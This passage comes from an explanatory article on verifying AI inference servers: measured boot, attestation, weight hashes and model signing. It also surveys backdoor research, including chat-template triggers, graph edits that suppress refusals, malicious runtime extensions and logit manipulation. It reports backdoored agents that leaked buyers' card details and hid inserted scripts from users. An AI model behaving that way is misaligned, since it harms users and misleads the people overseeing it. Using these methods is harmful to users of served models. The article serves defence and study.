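# Runtime attestation and measured boot for AI inference servers: what they protect against and what a weight hash cannot see

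## The parts of an inference server and the terms of attestation

An AI inference server is a computer that runs a trained model to answer requests. Most people who use a large language model send text to a server somebody else owns and get text back. Remote attestation is a family of techniques for checking, from outside, which software such a machine has loaded. The machine's hardware signs a record of the software, and whoever is checking compares that record with what they expected. Measured boot is the usual way to build the record while the machine starts. Runtime attestation extends the record to whatever loads or runs after start-up.

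Another, simpler check uses only the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the files can compute a short fingerprint of them, called a weight hash, and compare it with a published one. A match shows that nobody has altered the files. But a program has to load the weights before the model can answer, and that program also strongly affects the answer. The serving stack is everything that turns a request into generated text: firmware, operating system, driver, server program, settings, model files and the code that runs on the GPU.

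### One request, from arrival to reply

Suppose a client sends a hosted assistant two messages, a standing instruction to answer in French and a question about a rental contract. The request first reaches a gateway, a program that receives traffic for the whole service and passes each request to one of the machines behind it. *Online Serving*, part of the manual for the open-source server program vLLM, describes one such layer, Ray Serve, which balances load and adds machines as traffic grows. The gateway's routing rules determine which machine, and so which copy of the model, answers. If the client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the gateway can also read and rewrite the messages.

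The server program on the chosen machine handles the request. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes several processes that share the work: an API server that handles HTTP and prepares the input, an engine core that schedules requests, and one worker for each GPU. A machine whose four GPUs share one model runs six processes, and one with eight GPUs in four groups runs seventeen.

The API server can also run code that isn't part of vLLM. vLLM documents a launch option, `--middleware`, that takes the path of any extra Python function or class and runs it on incoming requests. Another documented option, `--served-model-name`, lets the operator choose the model name that appears in replies, regardless of which files `--model` loaded.

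A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template first combines the list of messages into one text. The template is a small program in the Jinja2 template language that normally comes with the model, inside the tokenizer's configuration. It determines how the French instruction and the contract question appear in the text the model reads, including the markers that show who wrote each message. The operator can substitute another template with `--chat-template`. A separate setting controls whether clients can send their own template with a request, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists it as off by default.

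The tokenizer then cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with an integer, its token ID. It has its own files and options (`--tokenizer`, `--tokenizer-revision`), so it may not be the one that came with the weights. The environment variable `VLLM_USE_FASTOKENS` swaps the library that does the cutting, and a record of the command line alone would not show that change.

From the API server the token IDs go to the engine core. Its scheduler chooses which requests to advance at each step and manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the GPU from reprocessing tokens it has already read. The workers do the arithmetic. Each loaded its share of the weights when the server started, and a fair number of settings bear on that moment:

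- `--dtype` sets the number format. On its default, vLLM runs a model whose weights are 32-bit numbers in 16-bit precision.
- `--quantization` selects a method for storing the weights as coarser numbers still. vLLM splits and quantizes while it builds the model, so the bytes in GPU memory can differ from the bytes in the file.
- `--trust-remote-code` lets the server run Python code that it downloads along with the model.
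- `--lora-modules` adds adapters, small sets of extra parameters applied on top of the base weights.
- `--load-format dummy` fills the network with random numbers, for speed tests. The weight file on disk stays exactly as it was.

A forward pass runs the token IDs through the network once and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler uses these scores to choose the next token. Settings such as the temperature control how random the choice is, and the server uses its defaults for any settings the client leaves out. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, these defaults come from `generation_config.json` in the model's repository, if that file exists. The operator can override the file, and can use `--logits-processors` to name extra classes that edit the scores before the sampler chooses. The server adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs another forward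 pass, repeating this loop until the answer is complete. The time this loop takes is called decode time. The server converts the token IDs back into text and streams it to the client.

The operator fixes all of those settings at launch, but vLLM also has network endpoints that change the model while the server runs. One loads an adapter. In development mode, another replaces the weights, and a third changes only the weights' version label. The manual restricts adapter loading to local development and warns against using the development endpoints in production, so the endpoints show what the software permits but are little evidence of what any operator does.

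### Hashes, signatures and two kinds of boot

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one bit of the input gives a digest that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct an input with a chosen SHA-256 digest, or two inputs with the same digest, so 256 bits can identify a file of several hundred gigabytes. In attestation, a measurement is a digest that the machine records of a piece of code or data before using it.

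A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed it and that the message has not changed since. The signature shows who vouched for the message, but not whether the message is true or the software it covers is any good.

Secure boot uses signatures to block unapproved software. The firmware holds a set of approved keys, checks each piece of code before running it, and refuses code that fails the check. *Chain of Trust Introduction* (2019), from the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard firmware interface, presents this as a way to validate every section of code that loads before the operating system. Measured boot, as *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains, records the digest of each piece of code in a trusted location and then continues without blocking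 anything, leaving the judgement for later. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, an older account from Safari Books Online, says that the machine may therefore end up in any state, but the record will show which one.

NSA's *Boot Security Modes and Recommendations* (2019) describes secure boot and measured boot as complementary. The difference between them matters a lot to the client of a hosted model. Secure boot limits start-up to programs that the device's owner trusts, according to *NSA shares how to manage UEFI Secure Boot*, an Intelligence Community News article on the agency's more recent guidance. The owner of an inference server is the operator or the company that rents the server to the operator. An operator who controls the approved keys can sign a modified kernel and boot it, and secure boot will have worked as designed. Measured boot would also let that kernel start,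 but it would record a digest that an outsider can inspect.

### The extend rule

The digests need a home that later software cannot rewrite. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, gives the reason: measured boot does not stop a bad system from starting, so nobody can rely on that system to report its own digests. The answer is a measurement register, a piece of protected storage that offers no command for setting it to a chosen value. Software can only extend it, under the rule

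new register = H(old register || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The register begins at a known value, such as all zeros.

U-Boot, a widely used boot loader, measures three components by default, according to *Measured Boot* in its manual: the Linux kernel image, the initial disk that the kernel starts from, and the boot arguments, a line of settings for the kernel. In this example, all three go into one register, and a toy hash replaces SHA-256 to keep the arithmetic short. The toy hash squares a number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, written as two digits. The digests are 41 for the kernel, 15 for the disk and 68 for the arguments. The first step joins the register's starting value, 00, and 41 into 0041, which hashes to 32. The second joins 32 and 15 into 3215, which hashes to 02, and the third joins 02 and 68 into 0268, which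 hashes to 44.

| What loads, in order | Start | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel (41), disk (15), arguments (68) | 00 | 32 | 02 | 44 |
| Disk (15), kernel (41), arguments (68) | 00 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Altered kernel (42), disk (15), arguments (68) | 00 | 18 | 08 | 25 |

Measuring the same three components in a different order gives a final value of 16 instead of 44, because each step hashes the previous step's result. The order is worth recording because code that runs first can tamper with anything that loads after it.

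The third row shows the attack that matters. The boot loader measured the altered kernel before starting it, so it had already extended the register with that kernel's digest, 42, when the kernel took control. The kernel can extend the register any number of times, but extending it with 41, the honest kernel's digest, only produces another value. To hide the change, the kernel needs a digest that changes the register from 25 to 44. With the toy hash, 45 works, and an attacker would find it in at most a hundred tries. With SHA-256, the equivalent search covers 2^256 possibilities, and no shortcut is known.

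That leaves an attacker two options. The first is to clear the register and record the digests of legitimate software in it, which is why, as Juniper notes, the registers clear only at a hardware reset. The second is to corrupt whatever takes the first measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference text on attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a chain in which code in read-only memory measures the boot loader and the boot loader measures the kernel, each before the next one starts. The kernel could then measure an application. Nothing measures the read-only code, so an outsider has to accept it on its manufacturer's word. Such a component is called a root of trust.

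### From the register to a verdict

It is hard to tell what loaded from the value 44 alone, so the machine also keeps an event log, which lists the components and their digests in order. The log can sit in ordinary, unprotected memory. To verify it, a checker starts from the register's known first value, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the real register. If anyone has removed, added or changed an entry, the two values will differ. Extending the register and writing the log are separate acts, though. In the old programming interface that Tribblix's *Tspi_TPM_PcrExtend(3)* (2004) documents, the log entry is an optional argument of the call. If a program leaves it out, the log no longer accounts for the register's value, and a sensible checker treats that as a failure.

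An attestation report carries the register values off the machine. The hardware signs them with a private key that should never leave it, and a certificate from the manufacturer authenticates the matching public key.

An operator could still save a report from a clean machine and send it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the party requesting the report first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the hardware signs it together with the register values. A report saved earlier would lack the new nonce. However, the nonce only shows that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older, and that the machine's state can change immediately after it signs. For example, if a server started in July and signs a report in October, the report is fresh, but its measurement of the kernel is three months old.

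RFC 9334, the IETF's remote attestation architecture, defines three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result. For a hosted model, the relying party is usually the client, who decides whether to send the prompt, but it can also be the owner of the weights. One use case in the RFC is a manufacturer that releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation. The client can get the result in two ways. In the "passport" model, the server obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to each client. In the "background check" model, the client receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses. One organisation may hold several of these roles, and if the operator runs both the server and the verifier, the client still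 largely has to trust the operator.

The verifier reaches a verdict by comparing the server's measurements with reference values, the measurements it expects if the approved software loaded. A policy can require an exact match, accept any member of a set, which helps when half a fleet has a new server build and half still has the old one, or accept any value within a range, such as firmware at or above a given version. Deciding where the reference values come from is harder. Birkholz and colleagues assume that a manufacturer typically supplies them, which seems reasonable for chips and firmware. But an inference operator assembles its own stack and may be the only party able to say what the right digest is. A client who has never seen the source code behind that digest learns that the server is running the software the operator named, but not what that software does with prompts.

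### Three kinds of hardware

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that attaches to a computer as a peripheral. It holds the measurement registers, signs reports and stores keys. Each register summarizes one area, such as firmware programs, firmware settings or Secure Boot values, according to NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024). A TPM is passive, and Birkholz and colleagues stress that another component has to send it every measurement. A TPM also does not hide the contents of main memory, so an administrator on a machine with a flawless TPM record may still be able to read every prompt that passes through. In the cloud, the TPM is often virtual, meaning that the provider's virtualization layer runs it as a program. Trusting its signatures then requires trusting that layer.

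A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an environment for running code that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner. The processor keeps other software out of the TEE's memory, measures what is first loaded into it, and signs reports about it. This can give a client evidence of which code is running and some assurance that the operator cannot watch it run. However, Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many TEEs the only clock lies outside the protected environment, so code inside cannot trust the time. This is one reason to rely on nonces. They also class TEEs as moderate protection, and reserve the high grade for hardware built to withstand people who open the chip, disturb its power supply or read secrets from its power use.

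A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted against the host. This is convenient for inference because an operator can run ordinary Linux and vLLM inside it without rewriting either. However, the verifier has more to check than it would with a TEE around a single small program. The VM includes its own firmware, kernel, system services, Python libraries and launch settings, any of which could alter an answer or leak a prompt. Separate GPUs complicate the check further. A server whose CPU and GPUs each sign their own reports has the same structure as the composite devices Birkholz and colleagues describe, such as a router with many slots, where each part produces its own evidence and one part gathers it for the verifier.

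The value of these checks to someone about to send a prompt to such a machine depends on which changes to the serving stack a weight hash, a measured boot or a runtime report would reveal, and on whom the client must still trust when every check passes.

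## What a weight hash fixes and what it leaves free

People who say they "hash the model" may be hashing only the weights, hashing a whole file, signing a list of hashes that covers every file in a release, or comparing a digest with one from a publisher whose identity they have checked. One of these checks can miss a change that another detects.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. According to its specification, *gguf.md*, a single GGUF file is designed to hold all the information a program needs to load a model. The file stores the weights as arrays of numbers called tensors, along with metadata, a list of named values that describe the tokenizer and the network's architecture. The metadata also includes the chat template, under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains. *Inference-Time Backdoors via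 Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. The paper represents such a file as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the template. Anyone can download the pair, replace T with T′, and upload (θ, T′).

### Four checks on one file

A tensor hash covers a model's weights and deliberately ignores its metadata. The llama.cpp developers wrote a tool to confirm that the weights were unchanged after a metadata edit, since any such edit changes an ordinary file hash. According to llama.cpp's *gguf-py*, the tool hashes the tensors both together and individually, so a mismatch shows roughly where two models differ. The manual for *llama-gguf-hash* lists xxh64 as the default, and users have to select SHA-256 themselves. xxh64 is a fast 64-bit function that works well for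 catching a bad download but offers little protection against someone who deliberately builds a matching file.

In GGUF, the template is part of the model file, so a whole-file hash covers it. But a harmless correction to the model's description also changes the digest, and you can't tell from the digest alone whether the description or the template was edited. Many releases for server programs such as vLLM instead keep the weights in several large files and the template in a small tokenizer file, so hashing only the weight files leaves out the template.

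A signed manifest handles releases of that kind. The publisher hashes the files, lists the hashes and signs the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, argues that signing each file separately would let the parts of a model become inconsistent and make users run many checks. To verify a manifest, a program checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list. The signer decides which files to list. An example in the documentation of Sigstore's *model_signing*, the reference library, uses an option to leave out the README and Git's own files, which is sensible, but the same option could leave out a tokenizer file. The library hashes files and portions of files, not individual tensors, so if a GGUF file fails verification, the user can't tell from the result whether the weights or the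 template changed.

All of these checks need an expected digest to compare with, and the fourth practice concerns where that digest comes from. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is benign. An uploader can alter the template, hash the result and post the file with its hash, and every download will match. The comparison is useful only if the digest comes from a party the user has reason to trust, through a channel the uploader doesn't control. For this reason, the Sigstore library has no default verification setting, and users must specify the identity or public key they expect.

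In the table, the checker has an authentic reference for every row except the last.

| Change to a GGUF release | Tensor hash | Whole-file hash | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody retrains or corrupts the weights | Differs | Differs | Fails |
| Somebody edits the chat template | Matches | Differs | Fails |
| Somebody fixes a typo in the metadata | Matches | Differs | Fails |
| Somebody edits a separate file in the release | Matches | Matches | Fails if the manifest lists that file |
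| An uploader replaces both the model and the expected digest | Matches | Matches | Fails if the checker insists on the original publisher's signature |

The last row is a harder case for GGUF than it looks. Fogel and colleagues note that model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to make the smaller, quantized GGUF files that people run. Quantization changes the numbers, so the converted file cannot match the developer's digest, even if the conversion was honest. A user can authenticate the volunteer who converted the file, but must still decide whether to trust them. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a chain of signatures, in which whoever converts a model verifies the original and then signs the new version with a link back to it.

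### Model signing so far

The tools for signed manifests are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing library in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The file format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June. One OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage anything.

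Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. They can also use Sigstore, an open-source signing system that removes the need to guard a key for years. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email address or an automated build job, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a fresh key for about ten minutes. The signer uses the key and then discards it. Anyone who checks the signature later relies on a timestamp or a public log entry as evidence that the signing happened within those ten minutes.

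That evidence failed in one case. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw the company found in Sigstore, which accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message. Combined with the way Sigstore treated timestamps, the flaw let an attacker who had stolen a single login token keep signing new files indefinitely under an expired certificate. Chainguard reported it on 22 November 2026, and the maintainers released fixes the same day. The flaw broke the link between a digest and a name, but a manifest with a forged signature would still have carried accurate hashes of a malicious model.

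Adoption of model signing is patchy. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's site for data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This is convenient for authors, but the signature covers whatever files were uploaded, even if someone had already altered them. The Coalition warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and verifying just before loading the files.

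Outside such catalogs, users often have nothing signed to check. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) says that Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models and that many repositories give only limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Fogel and colleagues find that guarantees for templates and other auxiliary parts are largely absent. Cisco's toolkit responds to the same gap by comparing two models' architectures and, if that is inconclusive, statistical features of their weights, such as the geometry of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network). Because those features survive further training, the toolkit can suggest that one model descends from another even when their hashes differ. Unlike a hash, it cannot establish that two files are identical.

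### The output as a function of eight things

Even a properly signed release is a set of files on a disk. Sharif, in an Internet-Draft that proposes signing each answer separately, observes that Sigstore covers model files at rest and does not cover the outputs of inference. Writing the output as a function shows how much lies between the two. Let m be the client's messages and y the tokens the server has generated so far. The server computes the probabilities p of the next token in three steps:

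x = tokenize(T(s, m))

z = F(x, y; θ, A, G, q, K)

p = S(z; φ)

T is the chat template, s the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and F the forward pass, whose scores z are usually called logits. Besides the tokens, F depends on

- θ, the base weights
- A, any adapters on top of them
- G, the computation graph, meaning which operations run and in what order
- q, the numerical precision
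- K, the GPU code that carries out each operation.

S is the sampler, and its settings φ here include any extra code that edits the scores. That makes eight arguments besides the conversation. A matching weight hash fixes θ and leaves the other seven free.

Besides the weights, a signed manifest of a full release normally covers the chat template, the architecture description, and often a file of default sampler settings. But the operator can override the template and sampler defaults at launch, so the manifest establishes only what the publisher shipped.

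The seven free arguments differ widely in how much they can change the answer. Non-malicious changes to precision or GPU code usually shift the scores only slightly. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a slight shift can change which one is chosen, and that changes the input to every later step. The template and the system prompt can add entirely new instructions to the model's input, and Fogel and colleagues built working attacks by adding a few lines to the template.

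Adapters change the computation inside the network. LoRA, the common kind, adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + cBA, where c is a scaling constant. If a server combines the adapter with the base weights in memory, the base file and its hash stay the same. If an operator saves the merged weights as a new model, its hash will differ from the base model's.

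*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) shows how much adapters can change a model's performance without any attacker. The researchers took Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added four public adapters for mathematics, code, general language and medicine. Summing the four lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a programming test. All four had passed a basic audit, which checks that an adapter names the right base model and changes the weights by more than a trivial amount. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only 7.5% passed. Most of those that loaded named a different base model, often presumably through carelessness. Aharon and colleagues add that a harmful adapter could also pass, because the audit doesn't check what the adapter does.

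The sampler has the last word on every token. Suppose the client from the earlier example asks, in French, whether the landlord can end the rental contract early. To keep the numbers small, let only three first words be possible, "non", "oui" and "cela", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The standard rule for turning scores into probabilities, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

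p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + e^z(3))

The three powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so "non" has a probability of 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. The operator then installs a few lines of code that add 2 to the score of "oui" before the sampler chooses. The scores become 2, 3 and 0, and the powers become 7.389, 20.086 and 1, which sum to 28.475.

| Scores the sampler uses | "non" | "oui" | "cela" |
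|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (as the network produced them) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2, 3, 0 (2 added to "oui") | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| 2, 6.72, 0 (5.72 added to "oui") | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.001 |

The most likely answer has changed. In all three rows, the network did the same arithmetic on the same weights, and the weight file has the same SHA-256 digest. Adding 2 multiplies the odds of "oui" against each other word by e², about 7.4, and the operator can bring its probability as close to 1 as they like by adding more. A client who sees a single "oui" learns little from it, because the unaltered server would have given that answer about one time in four.

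The operator could go further and set every score except one to minus infinity at each step, which would make the server produce whatever text the operator wrote in advance. So the correct weights alone don't rule out any output.

### Altered weights, and weights with a backdoor from the start

A weight hash is still useful because it takes little compute and reliably catches changes to the parameters that testing would probably miss. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) altered 1% of the weights in one layer of a face-recognition network so that it would accept a chosen impostor as a chosen legitimate user. For 15% of the 150 impostor-target pairs they tried, the altered network accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time, while its accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5% of the original. An accuracy test would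 hardly show a change that small, but the file's hash would be completely different. Dumford and Scheirer name a periodic hash check as the straightforward defence.

Language models allow much smaller edits. Tanveer changed about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters, or roughly 0.0002%. The edit took under six minutes to compute and made the model print a chosen marker word when the prompt contained a trigger. On eight ordinary reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Tanveer acknowledges that eight prompts are few, and the edit might show up on others. Comparing the edited model's SHA-256 digest with an authentic digest of the original reveals the change immediately, as it would reveal a corrupted download, a retrained model or a cheaper model under the same name.

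A hash check is reliable only if the system running it can be trusted. Dumford and Scheirer point out that an attacker who controls the operating system can keep the original file and give it to the hashing program while the model runs from the altered one. A client of a hosted model is in a similar position, because the operator could report the published digest whatever weights it runs. Even a reliable check of the file happens before the program uses the weights in memory, so it misses any changes made there afterward. Dumford and Scheirer also worry that weak functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 might let an attacker craft altered weights with the same digest as the original. The known practical attacks on those two functions require someone to prepare both files together, which a malicious publisher could do. No practical attack of either kind is known against SHA-256.

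None of the four practices protects against a backdoor that was already in the weights when the publisher hashed them. If Tanveer had released the edited Phi-2 as a new model, its digest would have been valid, its signature genuine, and every copy identical to the one the publisher meant to release. Google (2025) says its account of signing assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI says that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signature can bind test results to a model, so that a user knows who claims them, but the user still has to trust the claim.

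Finding such a backdoor requires examining the model's weights or behaviour, and the tools for that are still weak. Tanveer's scanner can work without a clean copy for comparison. On 22 models from its own development set, it labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, as suspicious, so it cleared none of them. The scanner can still help an investigator decide which models to examine first.

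## Experiments that changed a model's behaviour without changing its weights

Until recently, research on tampering with deployed models mostly involved changing their weights. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who could write to the model file on someone else's device or to the memory holding the model. They replaced a narrow subnetwork of an image classifier with a tiny network of their own that responded strongly only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appeared in the picture. On a standard set of small images, the altered classifier returned the attacker's label for every picture with the trigger and lost only 0.02% of its accuracy on pictures without it. A hash check would catch an edit to the file but not a later edit in memory.

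Later experiments achieved similar control through other parts of the serving stack. They differ in how easily someone inspecting the responsible part could tell something was wrong. This matters for attestation because a verifier can only compare a component with a version that someone has already judged acceptable.

### Files that travel with the weights

A malicious chat template needs the least access. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues built, the attacker downloads a GGUF model, edits its template and uploads the result to a public hub, without access to the training, the victim's server or any conversation. The edit adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may run to hundreds. When the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, those lines put a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt, in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative.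 Otherwise, the template produces exactly the text the original would have.

The researchers tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model ran under four conditions (original or altered template, with or without the trigger phrase), with 500 inputs per condition. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of simple factual questions correctly on average. The trigger phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by 1.7 points on average. Together, they reduced accuracy to 14.8%. Llama 3.1 70B answered one question in 500 correctly, while the Qwen models had the highest accuracy, at 25.3%.

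The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the original template correctly answered the priesthood, but with the altered template it answered medicine. A user who didn't already know his father's plans would have no reason to doubt that answer.

A second hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address in replies. No reply contained it in the three control conditions. With the altered template and the trigger together, about 90% of replies contained the address when the instruction was to show it in plain view, and 67% when it was to encode it, which worked mainly on larger models. The researchers also ran three of the models on four server programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the success rate varied by less than 5% on average, as expected, since all four run the template before the network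 runs. But the researchers added the trigger phrase to the prompts themselves, so these figures don't measure how often real users would set off such a backdoor.

The consequences can be worse for agents, programs that let a model act through tools such as a web browser. In a staged purchase, a browsing agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs with the trigger and in none of the three without it. The purchases still went through normally. In a similar demonstration, a coding agent added an attacker's script to a web application and did not mention the script when describing its changes.

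Those experiments had only a handful of runs each. A larger test used two public test suites for agents, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and ran 3,868 episodes in all with three models. About a quarter of the episodes combined the altered template with the trigger. On AgentDojo, the attacker's goal succeeded in 68.9% of triggered episodes for GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% for Mistral-8B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, against at most 0.8% in the control conditions. In most cases where the attack on Qwen3 failed, the model either worked only on the user's task or used up its token budget while still reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues don't credit it with any special resistance.

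The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every defence it tested is slightly too strong. On Agent Security Bench, a defence that adds protective instructions cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%. But the agent also failed every legitimate task with this defence on, which makes it impractical to deploy.

The team also uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face, which scans uploads for malware and for known dangers in model formats. The paper documents the scan of one of them, a Phi-4 model, which finished without a warning. None of the scanners examines the instructions a template gives a model, and a template with an added condition is still valid. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, had committed to a fix by the time of writing.

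In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, let a malicious template run arbitrary code on the server. The maintainers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Fogel and colleagues' attack uses only the ordinary features that every template needs, so a fully patched server is still exposed to it.

A user could have detected the altered template by extracting it and comparing it line by line with the one the model's developer published. A hash of the whole file would also work if the user had an authentic hash to compare it with. The line-by-line comparison produces false alarms because organisations often customise templates for good reasons. In a smaller experiment, with one model per family, Fogel and colleagues combined a safety-oriented template with a safety-oriented system prompt. Refusals of malicious prompts rose by 12.5% on average, and the models refused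 none of the benign questions. If an operator quietly removed such a template, the weight hash would again stay the same.

An attacker can make a deeper change by editing the model's computation graph. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) did this in *ShadowLogic* using ONNX, a format that stores a model's graph so that different programs can run it. They added a branch that detects a trigger phrase and then shifts the network's internal values in a direction associated with complying rather than refusing. The attack requires write access to the exported model file but no retraining.

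The experiment used two small models, Phi-3 mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and harmful requests from a public test set called AdvBench. The attack success rate was 0% for both original models, compared with 62% for the altered Phi-3 and 70% for the altered Llama. The extra operations added 1.2% to the response time, about 5 milliseconds on 400, which an operator would probably put down to ordinary variation. Because the experiment covered only two small models, it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a much larger one.

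Schulz and colleagues write that traditional model checksums don't detect the added branch. This is true of a hash over the weight tensors alone, and their first recommendation is to hash or sign the full graph definition as well. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and automatic comparisons whenever a company redeploys a model. Although they disguised the branch so that it was hard to spot by eye, a comparison with the original graph would still show the new operations. vLLM builds its networks from Python code instead of an ONNX graph, so its nearest equivalent to the graph definition is the model code, including any that the server downloads under `--trust-remote-code`.

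### Code that arrives as a package

Programs that run neural networks accept extensions because no program can include code for every kind of chip. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, wrote malicious extensions for two of these programs, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's TensorRT. The attacker must get the victim to install a package, for example by giving it a name similar to that of a genuine accelerator. The extension then runs with an ordinary user's privileges and can read and change some of the numbers that pass through the network.

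The paper's most striking results come from attacks during training. In one, the extension amplified a single doctored picture into a backdoor that worked 97% of the time on a standard image set. In another, it hid the victim's training settings in the finished weights, where an accomplice could read them. Both attacks change the weights before anyone publishes a hash of them, so the hash matches the altered weights and a client checking it would not detect either attack.

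A runtime extension can access less during inference than during training. For instance, a TensorRT plugin receives only the inputs of the operation it carries out, whereas an ONNX Runtime extension can access the weights and their updates during training. An extension can still change a model's answers at inference. Rahaman and colleagues added a small detector to the runtime that recognises a chosen group of inputs and adds a bias to the unmodified network's scores, the same operation as adding 2 to the score of "oui". On image classifiers, it gave the chosen images the attacker's label more than 99% of the time, with collateral damage of at most 0.7% on other images. Because the weights don't change, tools that scan the model for backdoors also miss the attack.

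A third kind of result involves both training and inference. In one paper, an extension recorded the 25 weights that mattered most to an image classifier during training, then flipped their signs after deployment. The flips took about a millisecond and reduced the accuracy of one large classifier from 89.0% to 0.5%. The paper suggests that such a small change helps the attack evade integrity checks. A cryptographic hash would still detect it, unless the flips happen in memory after the check, as in the in-memory version of Qi and colleagues' attack.

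Five malware scanners flagged none of the extension's binaries. Rahaman and colleagues say this is mostly because the scanners' public rule sets contain no rules for this class of program. A detector that used summaries of the network's activity and timing scored 0.492, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

An inventory of the installed packages or a measurement of the server image is the check most likely to detect this, because adding a package would change either one. Checking the graph that runs is harder because the runtime rewrites it for speed. The result depends on the versions of several programs, the optimisation level and the hardware, so there is no public list of correct optimised graphs to compare it with.

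Attackers have targeted packages in this position. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that gives applications a single interface to many language models. A compromised release, which Rahaman and colleagues describe as credential-stealing, was published on PyPI, the public index from which most Python projects install their libraries. They date the incident to 2024, but the report they cite, by Callum McMahon, is from 2026 and concerns version 1.82.8, so 2026 is more likely the right year. Stealing credentials doesn't change a model's answers, but a gateway handles every prompt and reply, and the same route could have delivered code that changed them.

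### A genuine compiler

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an unmodified deep learning compiler, the software that translates a model into faster code for a particular chip. The attacker trains a model, publishes it and waits for somebody to compile it, without ever touching the compiler or the victim's machine. The researchers used the official releases of PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, so inspecting the compiler would reveal nothing that shouldn't be there.

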